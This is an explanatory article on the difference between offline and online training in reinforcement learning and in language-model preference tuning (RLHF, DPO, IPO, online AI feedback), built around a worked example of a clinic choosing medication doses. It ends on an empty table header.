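# Offline and online training in reinforcement learning and language-model preference tuning, and when an outer-loop evaluation counts as training

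## What "offline" and "online" mean

Training is offline when every update to a model's weights uses a dataset fixed before training began, and online when the model produces new data as it learns and later updates use those data. The distinction is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from rewards, and researchers now also apply it to tuning language models on human preferences.

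An offline learner cannot try an action and observe the result, so it depends on what other people or programs tried earlier. This also means that nobody is exposed to the mistakes of a half-trained system. Most training runs are easy to classify as offline or online, but it is harder when someone runs a finished model, scores it, and uses the score to change the next training run.

### The vocabulary, with a clinic as the example

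Suppose a clinic treats high blood pressure and sees each patient once a month for a year. At each visit, the doctor looks at the state, which consists of the readings, the current dose and any side effects. The doctor then takes an action, which is to raise, lower or keep the dose. The reward for a visit is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is in the target range and 0 if it isn't. The environment is everything that determines how the patient's body responds. One patient's year is an episode, and the total reward over the year is the return. A single step, recorded as state, action, reward and next state, is a transition. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives these terms in their general form.

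A policy is a rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The doctor's habits are a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in the readings and outputs a dose. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it maps readings to doses, and each adjustment is called a weight update. A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

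Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, write the probability that a policy π produces a particular sequence τ of states and actions as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here d₀ describes the condition in which patients first arrive, and T describes how a body in state s responds to dose a. The clinic controls neither of them. It controls only π. The objective is then

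$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

J(π) is the total reward the clinic can expect if it runs π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. When an episode has a known length, as the patient's year does, γ can be 1, and J(π) is then the expected number of months out of twelve with the pressure in range.

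The expectation is over the sequences that π itself would produce. If the clinic changes the policy, it changes the doses, which in turn change patients' condition in month six. Records of patients treated under another policy are therefore samples from a different distribution. Offline and online training have the same objective, to raise J(π), but get their transitions from different sources. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, presents this as a grid of learning objectives and data sources, where standard online and standard offline reinforcement learning share a column because they have the same objective.

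### Three data flows

Levine and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, which the clinic could in principle use in turn.

In online on-policy training, the current network π_k treats a group of patients, the learner computes an update from their records alone, and the updated network π_{k+1} treats the next group. The simplest such algorithm is the policy gradient. For each recorded visit, the learner compares how the rest of the year went with a baseline, then shifts the weights to make doses followed by good results more likely and those followed by bad results less likely. The gradient is an average over the current policy's own episodes, so last month's records, which came from slightly different weights, give the wrong average without a correction. Each step therefore needs new patients, which is expensive.

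Online off-policy training reuses old records. The learner puts every transition into a replay buffer, a store from which it draws at random for each update, and the buffer comes to hold the work of π_0, π_1 and so on up to π_k. Q-learning can make use of such a mixture. It learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after giving dose a in state s and choosing well from then on, and each update shrinks the squared gap between Q(s, a) and

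$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

That expression doesn't depend on who chose the dose a, so the transition can come from an older network or from a doctor. The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning that became known for playing Atari games, relies on this when it learns from a replay buffer.

Offline training uses a dataset D that is collected once and does not change during training. The policy that produced D is the behaviour policy, π_β, and the learner may know nothing about it. For the clinic, D might be ten years of treatment histories in which a changing staff of doctors chose the doses. The learner can go through these histories any number of times, but no patient receives a dose from the network until training is over. Levine and colleagues suggest that offline training may be the only workable option in medicine, because clinicians would hesitate to treat anyone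 with even a fully trained policy and could not consider using a partly trained one.

Switching from online to offline training can take only a small change in code. Levine and colleagues give a general recipe for Q-learning that alternates S steps of acting in the environment with G gradient steps on transitions stored in a buffer. Setting S and G to 1 and limiting the buffer to a single transition gives the textbook algorithm. Filling the buffer beforehand and setting S to 0 makes the algorithm offline. The offline version may perform poorly because the learner's estimates can be badly wrong for actions missing from the dataset, a problem called distribution shift.

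### On-policy and offline answer different questions

Data are on-policy if they come from the policy the learner is now updating, and off-policy if they come from any other, including an older version of the same policy. Training is online if the changing policy keeps producing data during training, and offline otherwise. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, treats these as two dimensions. *BCQQ* (2023), a paper on a quantum variant of Q-learning, likewise notes that an algorithm can interact with its environment during training without using its current best policy to gather data. All four combinations are possible, though one barely exists.

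| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | Policy gradient: the current network treats new patients, and only their records enter the update | The first update of a network whose starting weights are those that produced the logs |
| **Off-policy** | Q-learning with a replay buffer that keeps filling | Q-learning on the doctors' old records, with S = 0 |

The offline on-policy case is somewhat contrived. Suppose the clinic already uses a network to choose doses, logs a year of visits, and then starts training from that network's weights. At the first update, the data come from the current policy. That update changes the policy but not the logs, so the data are off-policy from then on. They stay on-policy only if the learner estimates how well the policy performs without changing it.

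Offline training is thus almost always off-policy, and some writers have called it "off-policy" or "fully off-policy". But off-policy training can also be online, as in DQN, which faces a much easier problem than an offline learner does. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021) explain in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a replay buffer holds data from a mix of the learner's own recent policies, so its contents follow the current policy with some lag, whereas the gap between the policy and a frozen dataset can grow without limit.

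Blondé and colleagues count acting in a simulated world as acting in the world. On that reading, a clinic that trains its network against a patient simulator trains online, even though no real patient is involved. If the learner instead fits its own model of patients to the old records and practises on synthetic cases from that model, Murphy classes the method as offline. The synthetic cases derive entirely from the fixed dataset, so if the model is wrong about some dose, no new observation will correct it.

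### Why "batch" fell out of favour

The older name for offline reinforcement learning is batch reinforcement learning, which Murphy still lists as a synonym. Levine and colleagues dropped it because "batch" also describes a method that updates the model on one batch of data and then collects another. Lange and colleagues had tried to clarify the term in 2012 by distinguishing "pure" batch learning, in which the dataset never changes, from "growing" batch learning. In deep learning, "batch" also means the small set of examples used for one gradient step, and the pseudo-code in Levine and colleagues' tutorial uses the word that way.

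Many real systems use growing-batch learning. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which a fixed policy gathers a whole batch of data, the batch is added to all the earlier ones, and only then does the learner update the policy. At the clinic, network π_0 might learn from the doctors' records and then treat patients for a year with its weights unchanged. The learner would then produce π_1 from the original records plus that year's data.

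Writers disagree about what to call this. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes almost exactly this sequence, from the logs of a previous controller to π_0 to π_1, and calls all of it off-line and off-policy. *MBCAL* (2019), a paper on recommender systems, places growing batch between batch and online learning. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses "offline" to mean the single-batch setting, which it contrasts with its own successive rounds.

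Much of the disagreement goes away once one says which period the label covers. Within one round, the dataset is fixed and training is offline. Over five rounds, the earlier networks produced much of the data that trained the latest one, so training is online with very infrequent collection. Counting the policies that collected data is more informative than either label. Li mentions a measure of this kind, deployment efficiency, which concerns how many different policies had to collect data before the final one was ready. In pure offline training, the learner's own policies collect nothing. Growing-batch training may use a handful of collecting policies, and ordinary online training can use many thousands.

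According to Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues, collecting data in a few large batches gives much lower quality and diversity than continual interaction does. It also makes each update matter more because, as Laroche and Tachet des Combes observe, a bad policy stays in use for a whole round.

### Other meanings of "online"

Some confusion would remain even if everybody agreed about growing batches, because "online" has several older and looser meanings.

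One sense concerns the size of each update. By a traditional online learning algorithm, Levine and colleagues mean one that takes a single sample at a time. Li defines online learning as learning from data that become available in sequence, and offline learning as learning from a fixed collection. Li therefore calls Q-learning online and DQN a mixture, since DQN gathers experience as it goes but also stores it in a buffer and samples from it. That is reasonable under Li's definition, but if the terms refer to where the data came from, DQN is fully online, because its own changing policy keeps filling the buffer.

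The clinic example shows how much these meanings differ. Suppose a programmer feeds the ten years of old records to the learner one visit at a time, in date order, and the learner updates the weights after each. Both older meanings of "online" apply, because the updates are incremental and the data arrive as a stream. But the training is offline, because the network's choices never influenced the records. Now suppose a network treats patients for a year and the learner then makes one large update from all their records. The update isn't incremental, but the training is online if the cycle repeats, because the data come from the network's own choices.

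"Online" can also refer to learning that continues after deployment. In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) note that a policy running in an industrial plant inevitably produces new data, so learning and deployment can alternate over the plant's life. They describe this as offline reinforcement learning applied repeatedly, which makes it another case of the growing batch, though an engineer might well call such a controller an online learner.

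"Online" can also mean "at run time", without any learning. Murphy uses "online planning" for computation that a system does when it makes a decision. He also describes the decision transformer, a model that learns from a fixed dataset to predict the next action from the history so far and the total reward still to come. The user sets a high target for the total, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward comes in. Murphy writes that this running target "is then updated online", though the weights learned in offline training do not change.

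### Training and evaluating

The decision transformer is typical of offline learners, whose policies eventually have to run in the environment. Levine and colleagues assume this when they define the problem. The offline learner's goal is a policy that earns as much reward as possible when it interacts with the environment, and J(π) is defined by what happens when π runs.

The clinic can find out directly through online evaluation. It freezes the network's weights, lets the network choose doses for, say, 200 new patients over a year, and averages their returns. If the average is 8.4, the clinic estimates that the policy keeps pressure in range for 8.4 months out of twelve. As in online training, the patients are new and the network chooses their doses, but the results don't change its weights. Training means computing weight updates, and "offline" describes the data used to compute them. A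 policy that learned only from old records was therefore trained offline, no matter how many patients it later treats in a test.

The clinic can also evaluate partway through training. It might copy the weights after 10,000 updates, try the copy on some patients, write down the result, and let the original keep learning from the old records. The training is still offline as long as nothing from the trial reaches the learner. If the clinic adds the trial patients' records to the dataset, it has begun growing-batch training. If it keeps the records out and lets only the score influence the next run, for example through the choice of a learning rate, the right description is less obvious.

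The clinic can also evaluate a policy offline, by estimating J(π) from old records without treating anybody. The standard tool is importance sampling, which weights each recorded episode by how likely the new policy was to make the same choices, relative to the old one. Li calls its high variance a critical problem, especially over many steps. To see why, suppose the network chooses doses without randomness, and at each visit the doctors picked the same dose a third of the time. Then only about one patient-year in 531,000 (3 to the power of 12) matches the network's choices at all 12 visits, and the simplest form of the method gives every other record a weight of zero.

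## What a learner loses when its data are fixed

An offline learner can't try actions, so it can't discover that a drug combination works well if the clinic's doctors never prescribed it. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside because no algorithm can fix it. They give much more attention to actions that are rare or missing in the data. The learner still assigns values to these actions, and if it greatly overestimates one, the policy may choose that action.

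### One lucky record

Suppose 101 of the clinic's old records are for patients with moderately high pressure on a medium dose. The doctors raised, kept or lowered the dose, and the reward was 1 if the pressure was in range a month later.

| Change of dose | Records | In range a month later | Estimated success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Keep | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
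| Lower | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The learner has no access to the last column. If it picks the dose with the best average, it will lower the dose for every such patient. It predicts that this will always work, but it works for only a quarter of them, whereas raising the dose would have worked for 60%. Going through the records again doesn't help, because the single record of a lowered dose still gives an average of 1.

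An online learner starts with the same mistake but soon corrects it. It lowers the dose for the next patient, and three times out of four the pressure stays out of range. When it does, the estimate for lowering drops to 0.50, below the 0.60 for raising, and the learner switches to raising the dose. On average, about two patients get the wrong dose before the switch.

A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate can correct an estimate that is too high, but it may never test one that is too low. If the best dose had been the one with a single record, and that patient had done badly, its estimate would be 0 and the learner would never choose it again. Online learners therefore choose some actions at random, which an offline learner can't do either.

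The example is adapted from *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which proves that picking the action with the best average can fail even on very good data. For any dataset size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which at least 91% of the records are expected to show the best action, yet the rule loses almost 0.3 on average, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Rare actions cause this failure, because each one may get a high average by luck. If the clinic's records had ten rare doses, each tried once and each with a true success rate of 0.25, there would be a 94% chance that at least one had a perfect record.

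### How the error spreads

With more than one visit, the mistake also distorts the values of doses with plenty of data. The Q-learning target includes the highest estimated value at the next visit, so if an overestimated dose has the highest value there, its error enters the target.

Suppose all twelve visits in a patient's year look like the one in the table, whatever dose came before, and the discount factor is 1. The highest estimate is 1.00 at the last visit, 2.00 at the visit before, and 12 at the first. The estimate for raising the dose at the first visit is 0.60 + 11 = 11.6, even though the records on raising are accurate and raising it every month would give only 7.2 months in range. The learned policy lowers the dose every month, which gives 3 months in range.

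A neural network can make this worse because it also produces values for doses with no records. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. The values can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum tends to select those that are too high.

During training, the learner updates values only at states in the dataset, so the mismatch is in the actions. Once the policy runs, its actions also lead to states the dataset may not contain. Levine and colleagues illustrate the problem with a result about imitation. Suppose a learner trains on an expert's label of the correct action in every recorded state, and errs with probability ε on states like those. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its total mistakes grows with H²ε, because one wrong action can lead to unfamiliar states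 where more mistakes follow. If the learner can run its own policy and get labels for the states it reaches, the bound grows with Hε. For a patient with twelve visits and an error rate of 1%, H²ε is 1.44 mistakes and Hε is 0.12.

To test how much the ability to act matters, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two identical learners at the same time on a simulated one-legged robot. One chose the actions, and both learned from the same stored transitions. The passive learner did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable while the active learner's were stable. In another test, an offline learner trained on a million transitions from an expert still failed, because it soon chose actions the expert hadn't taken and its value estimates for them diverged.

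*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reproduced the gap on Atari games. The active and passive networks gave similar values to the actions the active one ranked highest but different values to the rest, and on average their top-ranked actions differed in more than 75% of states. The passive network had severe, growing overestimates in only about 12 of the 57 games, so these probably don't explain the whole gap.

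More training can also make an offline policy worse. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, reprinted by Levine and colleagues, an offline learner's return rose at first and then fell sharply as the updates continued. A larger dataset generally didn't prevent the drop, which suggests that ordinary overfitting wasn't the cause.

### Coverage

Offline learning sometimes works without special precautions. Google's *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* stored everything that DQN agents experienced over 200 million frames of training on 60 Atari games, then trained new learners on these logs alone. Offline DQN did worse than the fully trained online agent on all but a few games. But QR-DQN, a variant that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average, beat that agent on most games and roughly matched it when trained on a random 10% of the data.

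*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) got much worse results on Atari with data from a single behaviour policy. The existing algorithms it tested performed worse than both online DQN and the policy that produced the data. The difference in data probably explains much of this, because Google's logs came from agents at every stage from beginner to expert and so contained many different actions and their consequences.

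Coverage is the requirement that the data include what a good policy would do. Rashidinejad and colleagues define it for a policy π through the smallest number C^π that satisfies

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^{\pi}\qquad\text{for all } s,a$$

Here d^π(s, a) is the share of π's steps in which it takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and μ(s, a) is the share of the data with that same state and action. If the data come from π itself, C^π is 1. If π ever takes an action in a state where the data never show that action, no finite C^π satisfies the condition.

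In the one-visit example, the dose was raised in 40 of the 101 records and lowered in one. If we treat those shares as probabilities, C^π is about 2.5 for a policy that always raises the dose and 101 for a policy that always lowers it.

The condition only has to hold for the good policy the learner is trying to match. Many earlier analyses required it for every policy, which would mean the doctors had tried even plainly bad doses in every condition. For problems with a single state, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that a suitably cautious learner falls short of the best action by an amount at most proportional to √(C/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the number of records and C is the coverage number of the best policy. A dataset with C = 10 therefore needs about ten times as many records as one with C = 1 for the same guarantee. Their bound for longer problems also weakens as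 the number of states and the horizon grow.

A learner that treats every average as equally reliable can choose a worse action even when the data cover the best one well. In the example, the best dose has 40 records, but the learner ranked the dose with one record above it.

### Two remedies and their coefficients

One remedy is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues write the constrained version as

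$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi,\pi_\beta)\le\varepsilon$$

In the constraint, D measures the distance between policies, and ε is now the largest distance allowed. Alternatively, the learner can subtract αD(π, π_β) from the value, so that the policy can move away from the doctors' habits if the estimated gain is large enough. At ε = 0 the learner copies the doctors, and with a very large ε, or with α = 0, it faces the original problem again.

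A common choice of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy that always picks the same dose, it is the logarithm of 1 divided by the share of records with that dose. It comes to 4.62 for lowering, 0.93 for raising and 0.52 for keeping. If the learner must pick one dose for everybody, its choice depends on α as follows:

- below about 0.11, it lowers the dose, because the penalty is too small to cancel the lucky record
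- between about 0.11 and 0.25, it raises the dose, which is correct
- above about 0.25, it keeps the dose, because that is what the doctors did most often.

The records alone don't tell the clinic which range it is in, because it would need to know the true success rates.

The choice of distance matters too. If the doctors had chosen among the doses at random, the data would be excellent, but a tight KL constraint would keep the learned policy nearly random as well. Levine and colleagues suggest that it may be better to restrict only which actions the policy can take, and let it concentrate on the best of them. In the example, excluding doses with less than 2% of the records would remove lowering and leave the policy to choose between the other two by their averages, though somebody would have to set that threshold.

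Fujimoto and colleagues' own method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), works similarly. One network learns to propose actions like those in the data, another adjusts them within a small range, and a Q-network picks the proposal with the highest value.

The other remedy is to reduce the values of actions for which the evidence is weak. For a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues choose the action with the highest

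$$\hat r(a)-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where r̂(a) is the average reward for action a, N(a) is its number of records and |A| is the number of possible actions. The setting δ controls how cautious the learner is, and a smaller δ gives a larger penalty. With δ = 0.1, the penalties are 1.43 for lowering, 0.23 for raising and 0.18 for keeping. The scores come to −0.43, 0.37 and 0.32, so the learner correctly raises the dose.

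This works over a wide range of δ in the example, but an extremely small δ would again make the learner pick the most common dose. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for a single repeated decision, no value of δ is optimal both when the data come almost entirely from an expert and when they are more mixed. However, one setting of δ does well across that whole range of data when the best action depends on which of several situations the learner is in and each choice affects only the immediate reward.

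When a neural network handles millions of states, the learner can't count records for each one. A common substitute is to train several Q-networks and subtract α times the spread of their estimates from the value estimate, assuming the estimates differ most for unfamiliar actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead adds a term to the training loss so that, with a large enough weight α, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. In theory, the smallest α that guarantees this bound falls as the number of samples grows, so an α that suits a small dataset may make the learner too cautious on a large one.

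All these methods therefore require someone to choose a number that sets the degree of caution. The obvious way to choose it, running policies trained with different values and seeing which does best, requires the online access that offline training was supposed to avoid. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) lists adjusting the degree of caution dynamically among the field's open problems.

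### A few rounds of new data

Caution helps a learner make good use of its dataset, but it can't supply missing experience. Training the same method on different datasets shows this most clearly. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) does this with its method BREMEN on four simulated robots. Each dataset had a million transitions, and the figures are average returns over five runs.

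| Robot | Trained on data from a random policy | Trained on data from a partly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 905 | 3,328 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,627 | 8,055 |
| Hopper | 270 | 2,058 |
| Walker2d | 254 | 2,346 |

Random actions rarely take a robot into the states that a good policy visits. If the learner can run an improved policy and add the results to its data, the next dataset will include more of those states. This is called growing-batch learning, and it may take only a few rounds.

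Matsushima and colleagues measure deployment efficiency by how many times a learner collects data with a new policy, and they distinguish this from the number of samples it collects. A learner that collects data I times and gathers B transitions each time has used I deployments and I × B samples. An algorithm may need few samples but change its policy after every one, which would be a serious problem for a hospital that has to approve each new policy before using it to treat anybody. They count a single fixed dataset as one deployment.

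BREMEN starts with a random policy and repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy collects a batch of transitions with its weights frozen.
2. The learner fits five models of the environment to all the data so far.
3. It trains a copy of the policy that collected the latest batch, by imitation.
4. It improves this copy on simulated experience from the models, in small steps that limit how far the policy moves, and the result collects the next batch.

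The copying and the small steps keep the new policy near the latest data, as the KL penalty does. BREMEN has no explicit penalty, but it does have a maximum step size, which Matsushima and colleagues chose from five values between 0.001 and 1.

In the main experiment, BREMEN and the methods compared with it had 5 deployments for Ant and HalfCheetah and 10 for Hopper and Walker2d, with either 100,000 or 200,000 transitions in each deployment. All results were averages over five runs. BREMEN learned successful policies on all four robots, while the other methods often made hardly any progress. These included BCQ, which the researchers reran after each new batch, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong online algorithm restricted to the same schedule.

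Without that restriction, SAC learned from far fewer samples than BREMEN and sometimes reached a better final policy. But it changed its policy after every transition, which meant between 100,000 and 500,000 deployments. A few rounds of data collection were enough to learn these tasks from scratch, though continuous collection still had an advantage. The experiments were all in simulation, where a bad deployment harms nobody.

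More recent work uses the same cycle to train robots. *OVOGO* (2026) starts from 500 demonstrations and 1,000 episodes from a policy, all in simulation. After each stage of offline training, the updated policy runs 100 new episodes on each of ten tasks, and these 1,000 episodes go into the data for the next round. *RL-100* (2025), which trains robots in the real world, also alternates between offline improvement and collecting new data. Within a round, it estimates from existing data whether a proposed update would improve the current policy, and accepts or rejects the update without running the updated policy.

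### Continuing online after an offline start

A learner can also train offline first and then collect data continuously. The clinic would train its network on the ten years of records, then let it keep learning as it treats patients. Prudencio and colleagues note that the starting policy is likely to be safer and cheaper to run than a random one, so the learner avoids some of the worst early mistakes of online training. Collecting more data can help even when the original dataset is large. Levine and colleagues cite a robot system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts and still improved considerably with online fine-tuning.

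Switching from offline to online training does not always go smoothly. Many of these learners have two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, argue that an offline critic can hinder learning once the policy and its data start changing quickly, because its old estimates no longer fit. They keep the actor but start with a new critic, which they warm up briefly before fine-tuning. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a new value network, which it trains on fresh transitions collected by the offline policy before fine-tuning begins.

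Other researchers skip offline reinforcement learning. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) starts from a policy trained to imitate a large dataset and does all its reinforcement learning online. The dataset provides a reasonable first policy, but the learner never has to estimate the value of untried actions from fixed data.

There is no agreed method for the online stage. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the algorithm as a setting to choose for each problem, since no method is best in every environment. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) partly explain why in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that fine-tuning should preserve the stronger of the pretrained policy and the behaviour in the dataset, while leaving the learner free enough to improve. In their experiments, the rule's predictions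 matched the results in 45 of 63 cases and were the opposite of the results in 3. Applying the rule requires knowing how well the pretrained policy performs.

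## Which parts of preference tuning are offline and which are online

Suppose the clinic also has a language model that answers patients' written questions about their treatment. Each whole answer is one action, so an episode lasts a single step. Answer quality can't be measured directly to provide a reward, so preference tuning relies on judgements about which of two answers is better.

It has up to four inputs:

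- the prompts, which here are the patients' questions
- the responses, which are answers from this model or another one
- the preference labels, each of which marks the better of two responses
- the reward model, which learns from the labels and then scores responses that nobody has labelled.

Each input can stay fixed or change during training. When researchers call preference tuning offline or online, they are usually describing the responses, and the term may be wrong for the other three inputs.

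### RLHF with a frozen reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe as follows:

1. The learner trains the model to imitate good answers. The result is the starting model, π_ref.
2. The starting model writes two answers to each prompt, people mark the better one, and a reward model r learns to predict their choices.
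3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the model's weights to raise the scores.

The second stage needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

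If the scores are 2 and 1, the first answer should win 73% of the time. The learner adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In the third stage, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where π_θ is the model in training. The penalty resembles the one that keeps an offline learner near its behaviour policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

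In the standard version, the reward model is frozen during the third stage. The language model may write a hundred thousand new answers, but nobody at the clinic reads them. The prompts come from a fixed list, and all the human labels were collected in the second stage.

### DPO and its fixed pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and no third stage. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the RLHF objective. For any reward r, the best policy is

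$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Z(x) would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The learner can therefore fit the policy directly to the labels. Let g_θ(x, y) = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is positive if training has made the answer y more likely. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the other, the loss is

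$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626 if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer becomes half as likely. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

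Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which the starting model writes both answers in each pair in the dataset D, and people label them. They add that in practice one would like to reuse a public dataset, whose answers may come from another model. If that model isn't available, they first train the starting model on the dataset's preferred answers to bring it closer to the model that wrote them.

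In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two gaps that can arise between the dataset and the model being trained. The first is present from the start if another model wrote the dataset. The second grows as training changes the model. Having the starting model write the response pairs removes only the first gap, so the data are still off-policy after the first update.

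### The same loss with fixed or fresh responses

DPO's loss works on any labelled pair, including one the current model has just written. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use a closely related loss to compare offline and online training with as little else different as possible. It comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logarithm of σ with a squared error:

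$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\ (y_w,y_l)\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(g_\theta(x,y_w)-g_\theta(x,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

where g_θ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss.

The constant 1/(2β) is in Guo and colleagues' notation. With β = 1, training pushes the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's toward about 1.65 times its value under the starting model.

The prompts come from a distribution p and the responses from a distribution μ. In the offline version, μ is whatever produced the fixed dataset. In the online version, μ = π_θ, so the current model generates both responses in each pair. Tang and colleagues use the same fixed list of prompts and the same loss in both versions. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that the online version of IPO, which is usually described as an offline method, is equivalent to Nash-MD,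 which was online from the outset.

Fresh responses have no labels, so changing μ also requires someone or something to label them. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a model with 11 billion parameters labels a fixed set of pairs in place of human raters. The offline learner trains directly on those pairs. For the online learner, the researchers fit a smaller preference model to the same pairs and then use it to label the fresh responses, so both learners depend on the same original judgements.

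In one of their checks, they saved every batch from an online run, in order, and then trained a second copy of the starting model on this log. The second run was offline, because its dataset was complete before it began, but it made the same updates as the first, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Each batch in the log came from the same weights the second learner had reached at that point, so its data were on-policy at every step. Offline data usually become off-policy after the first update, and this exception isn't useful because it requires a finished online run.

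### Who labels the fresh responses

A person could label each new pair as training goes on, but this would be slow and expensive. Guo and colleagues give the job to a second language model, in a method called online AI feedback (OAIF). At each step:

1. The learner draws a prompt from a fixed list.
2. The current model writes two responses.
3. The annotator, a separate model with frozen weights, picks the better one.
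4. The learner updates the current model with the DPO loss, or with another loss for preference pairs.

The learner treats the two responses as ordinary data and doesn't calculate how a change in the weights would have changed the text. The update is therefore the same as in offline DPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the method as the DPO loss with both responses drawn from the current model.

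The new labels come from a language model instead of people. Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, whose labels matched human labels on 69% to 73% of pairs, depending on the task. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affects its choice. Its choices also depend on its instructions. When they told it to prefer shorter responses, the trained model's average response fell from about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 40. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) keeps the online set-up but has the annotator give a score instead of choosing between two responses.

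A reward model can also do the labelling. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to a prompt from the language model, score them with a frozen reward model, and use the best and worst as a DPO pair. For maths problems, they instead use a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one.

They also train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses every response instead of one pair. In their version, each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, and the learner makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem and three are correct. If a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average is 0.375, so the correct solutions have an advantage of 0.625 and the wrong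 ones −0.375. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In iterated DPO, the model writes a batch of responses, trains on labelled pairs of them, and then writes the next batch. A reward model often supplies the labels, but people can label each batch instead. Iterated DPO with human labels is a form of growing-batch training.

| Method | Prompts | Responses | Preference labels | Reward model | Usual name |
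|---|---|---|---|---|---|
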